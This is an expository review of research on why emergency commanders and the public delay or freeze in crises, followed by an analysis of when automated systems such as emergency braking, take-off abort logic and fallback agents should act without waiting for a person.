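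The commanders also worried about the harm they might cause by failing to act, so blame did not simply push them towards doing nothing. Power and Alison contrast this with earlier research on omission bias, and suggest that a job whose whole purpose is to intervene may even create the opposite bias, towards action. If so, the effect of blame depends on what the commander expects to have to explain later. Handing the choice to a machine wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. Whoever authorised the machine would still have to answer for it, so the fear might move to the earlier decision about whether to switch it on.

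Commanders were also more distracted when they did not know whether they could rely on a colleague than when they distrusted one. They coped quite well with someone they distrusted because they gave the task to somebody else. They found it hard to overrule someone they trusted strongly.

Many commanders said that their sense of responsibility eventually led them to act. A fire commander recalled that if they had not acted, thousands of litres of ammonia would have leaked into the surrounding area. A police commander said that he had never felt he had enough information at an incident, and that at some point you have to trust your own judgement.

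These accounts are believable, but memory is unreliable, and the commanders knew how each incident had ended when they explained what they had been thinking. The interviewers asked them to choose difficult decisions and then asked about the biggest barriers, which made them likely to hear about barriers. The interviewers didn't collect a matching set of decisions that the same commanders had made quickly. Power and Alison also chose not to count how many commanders mentioned each fear, because the interviews had followed different paths and percentages would have been misleading, so we don't know whether most of the 31 commanders feared blame or a few described it memorably.

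Power and Alison say they did not ask about the length of delays in a way that would let them compare cases. The interviews therefore support the claim that commanders facing bad options weigh the harms on both sides and find it painful, but can't show that the weighing caused a delay or that the delay made anything worse.

### Experiments with soldiers and students

An experiment could settle some of this, since researchers can change one factor at a time. *Avoidant authority* (2023) describes an experiment on whether power makes people more decisive. Laboratory studies had suggested that it does, because powerful people feel freer to act, but studies of real commanders had suggested the opposite, perhaps because the person in charge also gets the blame.

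The researchers gave 234 US Army soldiers at three bases eight scenarios, some military and some not, with 16 decisions in total. Each decision offered an active option, which made progress towards the goal, and an avoidant option, which meant holding back for fear of harming others. The researchers assigned the soldiers the role of either a battalion commander (higher rank) or a company commander (lower rank). After each scenario, the soldiers rated how much power they felt they had, from 0 to 100.

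Assigned rank made no measurable difference to which option the soldiers chose or how long they took. In the military scenarios, soldiers leaned slightly more towards the avoidant option when they felt more powerful. Each additional point on the power scale was associated with roughly 1% higher odds of avoidance, compared with the non-military scenarios. The researchers controlled rank but not the feeling of power, so something else may explain this association. For example, a grave scenario might make a soldier feel both more powerful and more cautious.

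Soldiers made avoidant choices faster than active ones in the non-military scenarios, but at almost the same speed in the military scenarios. The faster avoidant choices fit ordinary avoidance better than inertia. Because soldiers had to pick one of two options, hesitation could show up only as a slower response.

Some people tend to maximise, meaning that they hold out for the best option when others would settle for one that is good enough. Shortland, Alison and Thompson (2020), in *Military maximizers*, found that this tendency influenced the decisions of military personnel. Maximisers would plausibly have particular trouble with least-worst choices, where no option looks like the best one.

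May, Palace and colleagues (2025), in *Virtue, Choice, and Storytelling*, tested a possible remedy. Their 119 participants were mostly young women, with an average age of 23, and only six had any experience of emergency decisions. The participants explored an online scene built from 360-degree photographs, with police sirens in the background. A suicide bomber was holding four hostages, and a badly injured woman lay on the floor. A rescue attempt might set off the bomb and kill everyone. In the story, the participants were confident they could save the woman, but they might then have no time for the hostages.

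All the participants read that their job was to save as many people as possible. One group also read, in a "grim story", that saving everyone isn't always possible and that it is acceptable to save a few rather than risk everyone. All the participants then chose whether to save the woman, save the hostages, defer to someone else, make no decision or answer "I don't know".

May and colleagues classed saving the woman as the optimal choice and the other four answers as sub-optimal. Of those who read the grim story, 40% gave a sub-optimal answer, compared with 75% of the others. The difference is large, but neither figure is a rate of stalling, because the most common sub-optimal answer was trying to save the four hostages. Storming a building to free them may be a terrible mistake, but it is still a decision to act.

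The grim story also came close to giving participants the answer the researchers considered right. A sentence giving permission to save only a few people changed which option participants chose. Such a sentence might also help a real commander accept a bad option sooner, but the experiment did not measure that.

May and colleagues also calculated an inertia score from the choice itself and answers to a questionnaire about feelings such as paralysis and fear of blame. They weighted these components on theoretical grounds. Their main statistical model explained about 11% of the variation in the score. They report that people who rely on intuition showed more inertia, but this held for only one of the five sets of weights they tried.

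### Experts who don't stall

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues described a very different sort of commander. In the 1980s they interviewed expert firefighters, who rarely seemed to agonise over options. Klein's account, called recognition-primed decision making, has since found support in many other fields. As Alison and colleagues summarise it, experts match what they see to patterns stored from experience. This brings a response to mind, and they act on it if they judge it good enough. Otherwise they consider the next response that comes to mind, without ever comparing the options side by side.

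A commander at an ordinary kitchen fire might see the colour of the smoke and where it is coming from, and think of taking a hose through the back door. If she finds no reason why that would fail, she can give the order without asking whether the front door would be slightly better.

The method stops as soon as an option passes the test, so it depends on having an option that can pass. Suppose the plume commander will accept only a plan in which nobody dies. Evacuation and sheltering both fail, so she has to start again. She could lower her standard and look for the plan with the fewest deaths, but then she would have to compare the options, which recognition had allowed her to skip.

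A commander also needs a pattern to recognise, but Shortland and colleagues argue that many critical incidents resemble nothing in the decision-maker's experience. *Decisional Conflict*, a book chapter on the armed forces, argues that recognition-primed decision making does not satisfactorily explain choices in which every outcome looks bad. In *Colliding sacred values*, Shortland and Alison (2019) propose a theory of such choices, based on accounts from soldiers with combat experience, and present it as testable.

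Klein's account therefore probably applies when the emergency is of a familiar kind, at least one option is acceptable, and the person who recognises what to do can also give the order. Inertia is more likely when the event is new, every option will hurt someone, the order can't be taken back, and several agencies have to agree. The same commander could send crews into the burning tower without hesitation and, later that night, stall over what to do about the smoke.

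Experience may not fully protect commanders from stalling. Power and Alison think their commanders recognised the warning signs of trouble, as Klein would expect, but that some then got stuck thinking about the consequences. Someone with 24 years of service has more responses to draw on but also more disasters to remember. When the commanders talked about the damage the media could do, they tended to mention famous tragedies such as Hillsborough, the 1989 football stadium crush, rather than their own incidents.

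Klein's approach was designed to explain how experts manage to decide, while Alison's group wanted to know why they sometimes don't. We can't tell from either set of interviews how often commanders stall. A better test would be to put the same people through a familiar emergency and an unfamiliar one, time their decisions and have independent experts judge the results.

### Helping people decide

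If simple measures can get commanders to decide in time, hesitation is a weaker reason for handing the choice to a machine. Researchers have proposed several such measures but have hardly tested them on commanders.

Someone could set explicit deadlines by working out when each option will expire and telling the commander, for example, that she has until minute 15 to order an evacuation. Commanders may need this more than they realise. Those Power and Alison interviewed said that time passed faster than they noticed, and one said that ten hours at an incident can feel like 20 minutes.

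There is little direct evidence that deadlines help. The air crash exercise provided only weak evidence in their favour, and Dhar and Nowlis found that time pressure made shoppers defer less often, but only for some kinds of choice. Alison and colleagues, reviewing other research, report that people under time pressure consider fewer options and are more likely to act, but are not always more accurate. Power and Alison suspect that too much pressure is as harmful as too little, and say that nobody has yet worked out how much is best for commanders. A deadline is easy to try, and the main risk is setting it too early, before information worth waiting for has arrived.

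Power and Alison recommend making the overriding goal concrete rather than abstract, drawing on long-standing research into motivation at work. "Save life" is too vague to help a commander choose between evacuation and shelter. Teams would know what to give up if the goal were "Get everyone over 70 out of the smoke's path before it arrives, even if that means leaving the power station to burn." The exercise results are consistent with this advice but don't test it, because the issues with clear goals also involved fewer agencies.

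Stating such a goal is hard because, like the decision itself, it requires somebody to say whose safety comes first. Anyone designing a machine to make the decision would have to settle the same question, so automating the last step won't supply a goal if the gold commanders can't agree on one.

**If-then rules.** The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that", which he called implementation intentions. Power and Alison cite his work to argue that people need to know in advance how to pursue a goal in different circumstances. For the plume, the services might agree that if the wind turns towards the estate and no reading has arrived within ten minutes, the commander will order everyone to shelter.

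A rule like this lets commanders deliberate in advance, when they have time. It may also ease the fear of blame, because the commander can point to something that all the agencies signed. For emergency command, though, it remains a recommendation. May and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on fixed protocols can make responders rigid, and a rule written for last year's fire may not suit this one. Engineers could build the same rule into a machine. Leaving it with a commander allows her to depart from it if she notices that it doesn't fit, but she might also use this freedom to start deliberating again.

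Commanders disagreed about keeping a log during an incident. Those in the fire and ambulance services found it impractical to fill in forms while running an emergency, but police commanders seemed to gain confidence from it. One took detailed notes so that people could later see the reasons for each decision. If the fear of an unfair inquiry slows commanders down, a quick record of what they knew at the time might help, perhaps written by a colleague. Power and Alison did not test this, and the extra paperwork could easily take more time than it saves.

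**Practice with least-worst choices.** Researchers recommend practice more often than any other remedy, and British services already use immersive exercises like the air crash for training. Power and Alison suggest giving commanders difficult thought problems early in their careers, to build decision-making skills as well as technical ones. They say future research should examine whether such training makes anyone more decisive. This can't be determined from the air crash exercise, because it had no comparison group of responders without the training.

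The grim story is the only one of these ideas with its own experiment, which used mostly students and measured which option they chose. May and colleagues mention an earlier virtual-reality study by some of the same researchers, which compared students with firefighters and paramedics in a moral emergency. The professionals took the same action as the students but regretted it significantly less. Experience may therefore make a terrible choice easier to live with, which could matter to commanders who stall because they dread what comes afterwards.

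## Do people freeze when danger is immediate?

Someone whose bedroom wall is cracking has seconds to decide and usually no training, whereas the plume commander has perhaps a quarter of an hour. In surveys after earthquakes and tornadoes, between a tenth and a little over a third of survivors say they stayed still at some point. Those who describe the experience in detail usually say it lasted seconds. People seem to lose far more time afterwards, when they can move but aren't sure they need to.

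### How many people stay still

The largest of these surveys covered two 2011 earthquakes, in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Tohoku, Japan. *Behavioral Response in the Immediate Aftermath of Shaking* (Jon, Lindell and colleagues, 2016) reports that the most common response during the shaking was to freeze in place (34%). Another 20% left the building at once, 12% dropped, took cover and held on, and 2% carried on with what they were doing.

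The researchers sent questionnaires to 600 randomly chosen households in Christchurch and 600 in the Japanese city of Hitachi. They got usable answers from 43% of the Christchurch households and 55% of those in Hitachi, at least six months after the earthquakes. "I froze" was not one of the possible answers. People chose "stopped what they were doing but stayed where they were", which could describe someone who couldn't move or someone who waited to see how bad the shaking would get and sensibly kept off the stairs. In Christchurch the severe shaking lasted only 12 seconds, so anyone who hesitated had little time to do anything else.

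*Mortality in the L'Aquila (Central Italy) Earthquake of 6 April 2009* (Alexander and Magni, 2013) includes results from Magni's interviews with 250 survivors in temporary housing. Slightly more than a third had tried to get out, about as many had done nothing, and almost one in seven had sought shelter indoors. The earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m., when 77% of the interviewees were in their bedrooms, so some of those who did nothing may have been barely awake.

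Massazza, Brewin and Joffe (2020) describe something closer to bodily freezing in *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster*. They asked 104 survivors of the 2016–2017 earthquakes in central Italy to describe their worst moments in their own words, without a checklist. Physical immobility came up in 37% of the interviews. One man said his legs felt as if they weighed 200 kilos. The immobility usually lasted a few seconds, less often a few minutes, and it often ended when somebody nearby urged the person to move. Some of the people who froze must also have acted purposefully, because 72% of survivors described purposeful action and 64% described helping others.

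Fewer tornado survivors reported standing still. *Factors associated with injuries among tornado victims in Yancheng and Chifeng, China* (Deng, Lv and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of people whose houses a tornado had damaged or destroyed. In Yancheng, 20% said they had stood still, compared with about 10% in Chifeng.

| Survey | Event | Survivors | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
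| Jon and colleagues | Christchurch and Tohoku, 2011 | 589 | First response was to stop and stay put | 34% |
| Alexander and Magni | L'Aquila, 2009 | 250 | Did nothing during the main shock | About a third |
| Massazza and colleagues | Central Italy, 2016–2017 | 104 | Mentioned being unable to move, or keeping still, at some point | 37% |
| Deng and colleagues | Yancheng tornado, 2016 | 94 | Stood still | 20% |
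| Deng and colleagues | Chifeng tornado, 2017 | 67 | Stood still | 10% |

The three earthquake figures measure different things, so they do not confirm one another. Someone who froze for three seconds and then dug out a neighbour counts towards the 37% but might not count towards the L'Aquila figure.

### The claim that a fixed share of people freeze

Writers on disasters often give a single figure, for all emergencies, for the share of people who freeze. Drury, Carter and colleagues (2019) put it at 15% in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, citing only *Why people ‘freeze’ in an emergency* (2004) by John Leach, a British psychologist who studies how people behave in disasters such as shipwrecks and air crashes.

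Leach analysed witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official inquiry reports from shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies, and found that witnesses often mentioned freezing. These accounts are good evidence that some people freeze, but they are a poor basis for estimating what percentage do, because the witnesses were not a random sample and were probably more likely to remember a motionless passenger than the many who kept moving.

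*How to Get Out Alive*, a *Time* magazine article (Ripley, 2005), brought a different version to a wide audience. According to Ripley, 10% to 15% of people stay calm and act quickly, another 15% or less weep, scream or get in the way, and the vast majority, whom Leach describes in the article as "stunned and bewildered", do very little. This is hard to reconcile with the other version, in which 15% of people freeze, because in Ripley's at least 70% are dazed and at most 15% become hysterical.

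The three-way split is much older than Leach's paper. Thompson (1986), in *Psychological Consequences of Disaster*, takes it from a 1974 review by Kinston and Rosser, who estimated that about three quarters of people are dazed, 12% to 25% are tense but coping, and 12% to 25% behave in grossly inappropriate ways. Kinston and Rosser built on the work of J. S. Tyhurst, whose *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* divided reactions into overlapping phases in 1951. Tyhurst also estimated that most victims are stunned and bewildered, so Leach's phrase may well come from his.

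These older estimates mainly concern a daze that sets in after people have survived a disaster, so they provide little evidence about whether people fail to escape while they still can.

Claims that a fixed share of people freeze have a long history but little support. The surveys range from 10% to 37%, even with generous definitions of freezing. Ripley also describes an experiment by Daniel Johnson, a psychologist who worked on aircraft safety in the 1970s, in which about 45% of participants stopped moving or speaking for at least 30 seconds while doing basic but unfamiliar tasks under pressure. The share probably depends on the danger, the task and how the researcher asks about it, so someone designing a machine has no good reason to expect 15% of people to freeze in the next emergency.

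### Overload or preparation

Leach (2011), in *Survival psychology*, argues that people freeze because their minds can't produce a response in time. In his account, a familiar cue can trigger a familiar action with little thought, but a new situation requires a person to hold a goal in mind, search memory and choose an action that serves the goal. Psychologists call the part of the mind that does this the supervisory system. Leach argues that threat weakens this system and reduces working memory, the small store of information a person can use at one moment. If the person has no practised response, or nothing in the scene triggers it, she does nothing.

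*Cognitive paralysis in an emergency* (Leach, 2005) proposes that the shortage of time itself inhibits the supervisory system. Leach's 2004 paper describes a vicious circle in which freezing delays evacuation, the delay increases the danger, and people then take even longer to get out.

*Why so many people perish needlessly in emergencies* (Jarrett, 2008) describes how Leach and Louise Ansell looked for this kind of impairment in 14 Royal Air Force aircrew on a two-week winter survival exercise. In the field, the crew were worse at finding locations on a map, a test of selective attention, than they had been in the classroom beforehand, and worse than a control group of colleagues back at base. They recovered after about three days. They were also worse at noticing lottery numbers in a dull ten-minute recording, a test of sustained attention, but their ability to switch attention did not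 measurably suffer.

The study shows that capable, trained people can lose some control of their attention in harsh conditions, but not that this loss makes them freeze. The crew were out in hail and snow, so cold and tiredness could explain some of the result. The tests also measured attention over days, whereas a passenger in a burning aircraft has seconds to act.

Leach and a colleague tested parachutists' working memory shortly before a jump, on landing and on a day without jumping. Before the jump, novices and experienced parachutists were equally impaired. They recalled fewer words than at other times but gave no wrong ones, which Leach takes as a sign that they had trouble retrieving anything from long-term memory. He suggests that this could explain "no pull" deaths, the 11% of parachuting deaths in which the main parachute fails and the jumper never opens the reserve. But the experiment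 tested memory for words and didn't observe anyone responding to a failed parachute.

In *Freeze for action*, the neuroscientist Karin Roelofs gives a more favourable account of freezing, describing it as a brake on movement. A region of the midbrain holds back fight or flight while the muscles stay tense, so the body is ready to act when the brake comes off. On this view, the pause gives a person time to gather evidence and consider possible responses before committing to one.

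Experiments support parts of this. Roelofs reports that volunteers expecting a mild electric shock saw coarse patterns better and fine ones worse. In a shooting task, participants' hearts slowed more and they moved less when they could prepare to act than when they couldn't. *Facing Freeze* found that 50 women standing on a pressure-sensitive platform swayed less when they saw angry faces than when they saw neutral or happy ones. However, a photograph of an angry face is a very mild threat. Ethical and practical difficulties make it very hard to collect data on how people respond to disasters, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine.

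The accounts differ most clearly about what happens just after the pause. Leach would expect a person who has frozen to be slow and confused, while Roelofs would expect her to be quicker to detect danger and readier to move. Both could be right about different tasks. A frightened passenger might notice a shape moving through the smoke sooner than usual and still struggle to read the instructions on an emergency door.

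The two accounts also have somewhat different implications for training. Leach's account favours drilling a specific response until a cue in the emergency triggers it. General experience may not be enough, since the experienced parachutists had as much trouble as the novices. Roelofs emphasises the ability to switch flexibly from freezing to action, so on her account training shouldn't try to eliminate freezing.

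In 2007, a man attacked a Dutch police officer with a knife. She froze for a moment and then shot him dead. If she had frozen for longer, he might have injured more people, but if she had fired immediately, she might have escaped serious injury. Acting quickly can also cause harm. The Psychologist describes people under threat who hurt themselves running into doors, and others who suffocated because they put on gas masks without opening the filters.

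How dangerous a pause is depends mainly on how much of the available time it uses up. In 1977, two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife. According to Ripley, people on one of them had at least 60 seconds to get out before fire engulfed it. A two-second pause would have used up a thirtieth of that time, while sitting still for 30 seconds, as many of Johnson's participants did, would have used up half of it and might have blocked the aisle for others.

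One Tenerife passenger, Paul Heck, had studied the safety diagram before take-off and shown his wife the nearest exit. After the collision, she could not speak or move until he ordered her to get off. Both survived, which fits Leach's view that a ready-made response helps, although we don't know whether the passengers who died had also studied the diagram. Her response also suggests that a short order can be enough to get a person moving.

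### Delay without freezing

People who can move often don't leave right away. US government investigators interviewed nearly 900 survivors of the 2001 World Trade Center attack and found that they waited an average of six minutes before heading downstairs, with some waiting as long as half an hour. Ripley reports that about 1,000 people shut down their computers first, and that at least 70% of survivors talked to others before trying to leave. Some were disabled or helping colleagues. One woman picked up her purse, walked in circles and looked for things to take with her.

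This is decision avoidance in the broad sense, but very little of it is freezing. It often begins with doubt about whether anything serious has happened. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* brings together several studies of the same attack, which found that people who felt less at risk tended to leave later.

*Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes an experiment in a Polish road tunnel that shows the early part of such a delay. Volunteers sat in a stopped bus while artificial smoke gathered around it. They talked about the smoke but stayed in their seats, even after a siren alarmed them. The first nine people decided to leave 27 seconds into the experiment's timeline, only after a recorded voice told them to go to the nearest emergency exit. The next few got up 23 seconds later. The volunteers knew they were in an evacuation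 experiment, so real travellers might have taken longer.

*Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* cites an unannounced drill at an underground station. Evacuation took up to nine minutes with only an alarm, and between one and seven minutes with the addition of staff directions, voice messages or visual displays.

People may delay leaving even when they sense the danger directly. *Acute respiratory symptoms and evacuation-related behavior after exposure to chlorine gas leakage* reports on 47 people caught in a chlorine leak. Three learned of it through an evacuation order and left immediately. The other 44 saw, smelled or felt the gas themselves, and 25 of them delayed. Almost half of the 44 had thought the gas was harmless. Delay was much more common among people with high exposure (21 of 27) than low exposure (4 of 20), though some may have had high exposure because they delayed.

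The instructions in a warning seem to matter a great deal. Thompson describes a study that compared how 278 families who had evacuated before a flood in Denver first responded to different messages.

| Message | Carried on as usual | Tried to confirm it | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some areas are flooding or evacuating | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| The river is rising | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Flood water is coming down the river | 29% | 25% | 46% |
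| Evacuate | 22% | 18% | 60% |

The researchers didn't assign the messages at random, so people told to evacuate may have lived nearer the water or heard the message directly from the police. The source of the message also mattered, as about 60% were sceptical when the advice to leave came from the media or people they knew, compared with 22% when it came from the authorities.

Sirens in Kalamazoo, Michigan, gave people about 14 minutes' notice of a tornado. Of 263 residents interviewed later, 48% had sought safety, 18% had disregarded the warnings and 22% had looked outside or turned on a radio or television to check. Among those who heard the sirens, 17% didn't know what they meant.

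Checking a warning is often reasonable, because warnings can be wrong. Police in Denver announced that people had 5 to 15 minutes to leave, but the water arrived almost three hours later. By then, as many as a third of those who had left immediately had returned home. Thompson also mentions that observers blamed the heavy death toll from a 1985 cyclone in Bangladesh on people's unwillingness to heed warnings that had proved unreliable before. A machine meant to reduce hesitation could therefore cause it by giving frequent false alarms.

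Telling people clearly what is happening and what to do would probably prevent much of this delay, and a machine can do that without taking over any decision. Members of the public may have little else to delegate. A train can brake automatically on an earthquake warning, but residents still have to get under a table or down the stairs themselves.

### Panic is rare

Drury and colleagues report that detailed case studies and research reviews have found mass panic to be rare, though emergency planners have often worried that frightened crowds will stampede rather than freeze. Survivors of fires, earthquakes and hurricanes commonly help one another, including strangers, but some evacuations have been much more selfish and disorganised than others.

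In the magazine Contexts (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke describes a fire at a Kentucky nightclub where people lined up calmly at two side exits. Some screamed, pushed or climbed over tables once smoke and flames entered the room, but they didn't attack one another to get out. Clarke concludes that more people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

There are exceptions. In *Quality of Life of Persons Injured on 9/11*, survivors describe crowds stampeding as the towers came down, and one says it was "every man for himself". Running from a collapsing skyscraper is sensible, though, which is one reason researchers dislike the word "panic". The word tends to imply that people acted unreasonably, when they may have acted reasonably given what they knew.

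Expecting the public to panic can cause delay. Drury and colleagues say that officials have withheld information because they feared the public's reaction, and that event staff have used code words for a fire. If people mostly wait because they doubt the danger, hiding it from them will make them wait longer.

Evidence is mixed on whether people respond faster when they are with others. *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* proposes that being with familiar people is calming and makes flight less likely. But *The influence of psychosocial factors on human behaviour in emergency*, which tested this idea on 173 survivors of emergencies, found less delay among those who were with people they knew. A companion can presumably either delay or hasten escape, depending on whether they say that everything is fine or tell everyone to get out.

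### When staying put is right

Alexander and Magni conclude that doing nothing in an earthquake like L'Aquila's could be fatal, and may be less safe than running outside. Their evidence is thin. They interviewed survivors, and 70% of the 308 people who died had nobody with them who lived to describe what happened. In 260 cases a collapsing structure killed the person instantly or quickly, so trying to leave might have made no difference. They also cite a study of the 1976 earthquake in Friuli, in north-eastern Italy, where agile people were most at risk because they rushed out and falling masonry crushed them in the street.

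Interviewing only survivors can make freezing seem less common than it was. Suppose that 100 people in a burning building freeze and 100 run, and that 50 of those who freeze die but only 10 of those who run. Researchers could then interview 50 people who froze and 90 who ran. They would find that 36% had frozen, when the true figure was 50%, and they couldn't tell from the interviews that freezing had been so dangerous.

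The size of this error depends on how many people died. The Christchurch earthquake killed 185 people in a large city, so including the dead would hardly change the share who stayed still. In an aircraft fire that kills most of those on board, including them could change the share greatly. Memory is also a problem, since Massazza and colleagues interviewed people 15 to 20 months after the earthquakes.

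In the tornado surveys, people who stood still were injured less often than people who fled indoors. In Yancheng, 11 of the 19 who stood still were injured, compared with 34 of the 52 who fled indoors. In Chifeng, the figures were 3 of 7 and 17 of 26. These groups are too small to show that standing still was safer, and the surveys left out the dead, who numbered 99 in Yancheng. Injuries were far more closely related to whether the house collapsed than to how people reacted. When houses are weak, running indoors may take people to where they are most likely to get hurt.

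At L'Aquila, a violent foreshock at half past midnight sent many people out of their homes, three hours before the main shock at 3:32. Their most important decision may have been whether to go back to bed. Going back turned out to be the most dangerous option, but nobody could have known that at the time. Staying out would have protected them much better than reacting faster to the main shock.

At the World Trade Center, many people in the second tower stayed because someone had told them to. Ripley notes that staying inside might have been right in other skyscraper fires. An automatic announcement based on the usual advice would have reached them sooner with the same wrong instruction.

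## When should a machine act without waiting for a person?

Designers of safety-critical systems often follow human-centred automation, the principle that a person always keeps final authority over the machine. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that this is right only in some contexts. People overlook things, misread what they see, and can run out of time even when they understand the situation. Inagaki and Sheridan add that it may be unwise to blame someone who had almost no time to act just because she held all the authority.

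The simple compromise of letting the person decide when to hand over could fail, because a commander who is too overloaded to decide about the smoke may also be too overloaded to delegate the decision. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, cites the engineer William Rouse's 1988 objection that anyone with enough attention to spare to instruct and monitor an automatic aid could probably do the job without it. In a 1993 experiment that Inagaki describes, tired participants with several tasks to do were less likely to switch on the automation, even when they were meant to use it.

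### Warning a driver or braking for her

Inagaki and Sheridan consider a driver who has not reacted to the car in front braking hard. Their imagined system works in three steps:

1. The computer classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe.
2. If the traffic seems unsafe, the computer checks whether the driver is braking.
3. If she doesn't seem to be braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the emergency brakes.

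Both checks can be wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the checks fail independently and that the brakes always work. When the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing, the chance that automatic braking prevents the accident is therefore the chance that the first check is right multiplied by the chance that the second is right. For a warning, the result is also multiplied by the chance that the driver acts on it. With invented figures of 95%, 99% and 70% for these three chances, automatic braking would prevent 94% of these accidents and a warning would prevent 66%.

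Braking does at least as well as a warning, however unreliable the computer is, because the third factor can't be more than one. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. The case against braking comes from false alarms. Both systems would react to safe traffic equally often. A false warning only annoys the driver and makes her trust the system less, but false emergency braking could get her hit from behind.

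A computer can reduce false alarms by waiting until the last possible moment, when it has more data. This works well for automatic braking but badly for a warning, because a driver who gets the warning later has less time to react. Similarly, in the case of the smoke plume, a machine that could issue an evacuation order in seconds could wait longer for a clear reading than one that needed a commander's approval first.

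Inagaki and Sheridan also analyse the case of a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer could warn her, make the steering wheel harder to turn, or briefly ignore her steering. Ignoring her steering prevents the most accidents when the computer is right, but stops her from making a safe lane change when it is wrong.

In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a system that blocked their lane changes, although blocking prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, and resist one that stops them doing what they want. If so, commanders might be more willing to tolerate a machine that gives an order they failed to give than one that cancels an order they gave. The computer in these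 experiments never made a mistake, though, so the results don't show how drivers would feel after a few false alarms.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that automatic action is "effective and indispensable" for avoiding such accidents. But their equations handle dangerous and safe traffic separately and don't include how often each occurs or how much harm each kind of error does. A designer needs both to decide whether the machine should act.

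### Rejected take-offs

In his earlier work on aircraft, Inagaki does weigh the consequences. Suppose an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway. Below a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather, the pilot should stop. At or above V1, she should take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but she has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start to slow down.

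A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure. According to *Rejected Takeoff (OGHFA SE)*, an analysis of 74 rejected take-offs that ran off the end of the runway found that some of the crews were unsure whether the aircraft could fly.

Inagaki built a probability model in which the alert can be false, the pilot can misunderstand it or hesitate, and the harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation. After calculating the expected loss following an alert, he concluded that neither the computer nor the pilot should always make the decision. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, who should have authority depends on the circumstances.

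The best decision-maker can therefore change within seconds because the amount of time left changes, even though the pilot and the computer are just as capable as before. A designer who asks only whether pilots or computers decide better would miss this.

Part of the difficulty may come from the display. The same "engine failure" message means "stop" if it appears before V1 and "go" if it appears after, so the pilot has to interpret it when she has the least time. Inagaki proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments with Takae and Moray, he found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with authority shifting between person and computer.

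Pilots can also make more of the decision beforehand. In Flying's *Rejected Takeoffs Reconsidered*, an airline pilot describes hesitating during a low-speed rejected take-off because he was trying to diagnose the problem. He recommends talking through likely threats before the flight and following simple rules set in advance, much like the if-then rules proposed for emergency commanders.

### What happens when nobody answers

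*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a low-stakes trial of fallback automation. At the University of Southern California, software assistants called Fridays helped a research group arrange meetings. At first, a Friday that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the Friday decided for itself. This helped, but one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting because the time had run out and it had to choose.

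A machine can waste people's time by waiting for a person or by acting without one. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a general way to compare such errors. They calculate whether the person or the machine has the better expected result, based on each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, and how good or bad each outcome would be. Their method doesn't consider how quickly each responds. Scerri and colleagues include speed by calculating the chance that a person replies at each moment, the likely quality of her decision and the growing harm from waiting.

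A simpler illustration is enough to show how hesitation enters the comparison. It starts when an alarm has gone off and uses these quantities:

- p is the probability that the danger is real.
- q is the probability that a person responds in time.
- m is the probability that a person who responds wrongly declines to act on a real danger.
- f is the probability that a person who responds wrongly acts on a false alarm.
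- M is the cost of a miss, and F is the cost of acting on a false alarm.

In this model, acting on a real danger and ignoring a false alarm cause no loss. When a person responds, her errors produce an expected loss of H = p·m·M + (1 − p)·f·F. If she doesn't respond, the expected loss is pM if the machine does nothing and (1 − p)F if it acts.

The table compares three arrangements in three invented cases. A person responds in time 60% of the time (q = 0.6), wrongly declines 10% of the time (m = 0.1) and wrongly acts 20% of the time (f = 0.2).

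| | Expected loss | Collision braking (p = 0.9, M = 100, F = 5) | Toxic smoke alarm (p = 0.5, M = 100, F = 60) | Rare alarm, catastrophic false response (p = 0.01, M = 100, F = 1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine acts at once | (1 − p)F | 0.5 | 30 | 990 |
| Person only | qH + (1 − q)pM | 41.5 | 26.6 | 119 |
| Person first, with fallback automation | qH + (1 − q)(1 − p)F | 5.7 | 18.6 | 515 |

Each arrangement is best in one of the three cases. In the braking case, H is 9.1 (9 from wrongly declining and 0.1 from wrongly acting), so a person who responds does worse than the machine, and asking her first only adds errors. For the smoke alarm, her judgement is better than acting on every alarm, but if she stays silent, acting is better than doing nothing. For the rare alarm, it is best to do nothing unless she responds.

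To see what fallback automation adds, subtract its expected loss from that of relying on the person alone. The term qH cancels, because the two arrangements are identical whenever she responds, which leaves:

(1 − q) × [pM − (1 − p)F]

Fallback automation is better exactly when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(M + F). The danger therefore has to be more than 4.8% likely in the braking case, 37.5% in the smoke case, and 91% in the rare case.

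The probability that a person fails to respond, 1 − q, appears only outside the brackets, so it changes the size of fallback automation's gain or loss but can't turn a gain into a loss. With the figures above, fallback automation saves 35.8 units in the braking case and adds 395.6 in the rare case. If only one person in ten responded to the rare alarm, it would add 890. More hesitation therefore weakens the argument for fallback automation in the rare case, because the machine would act more often and do more harm.

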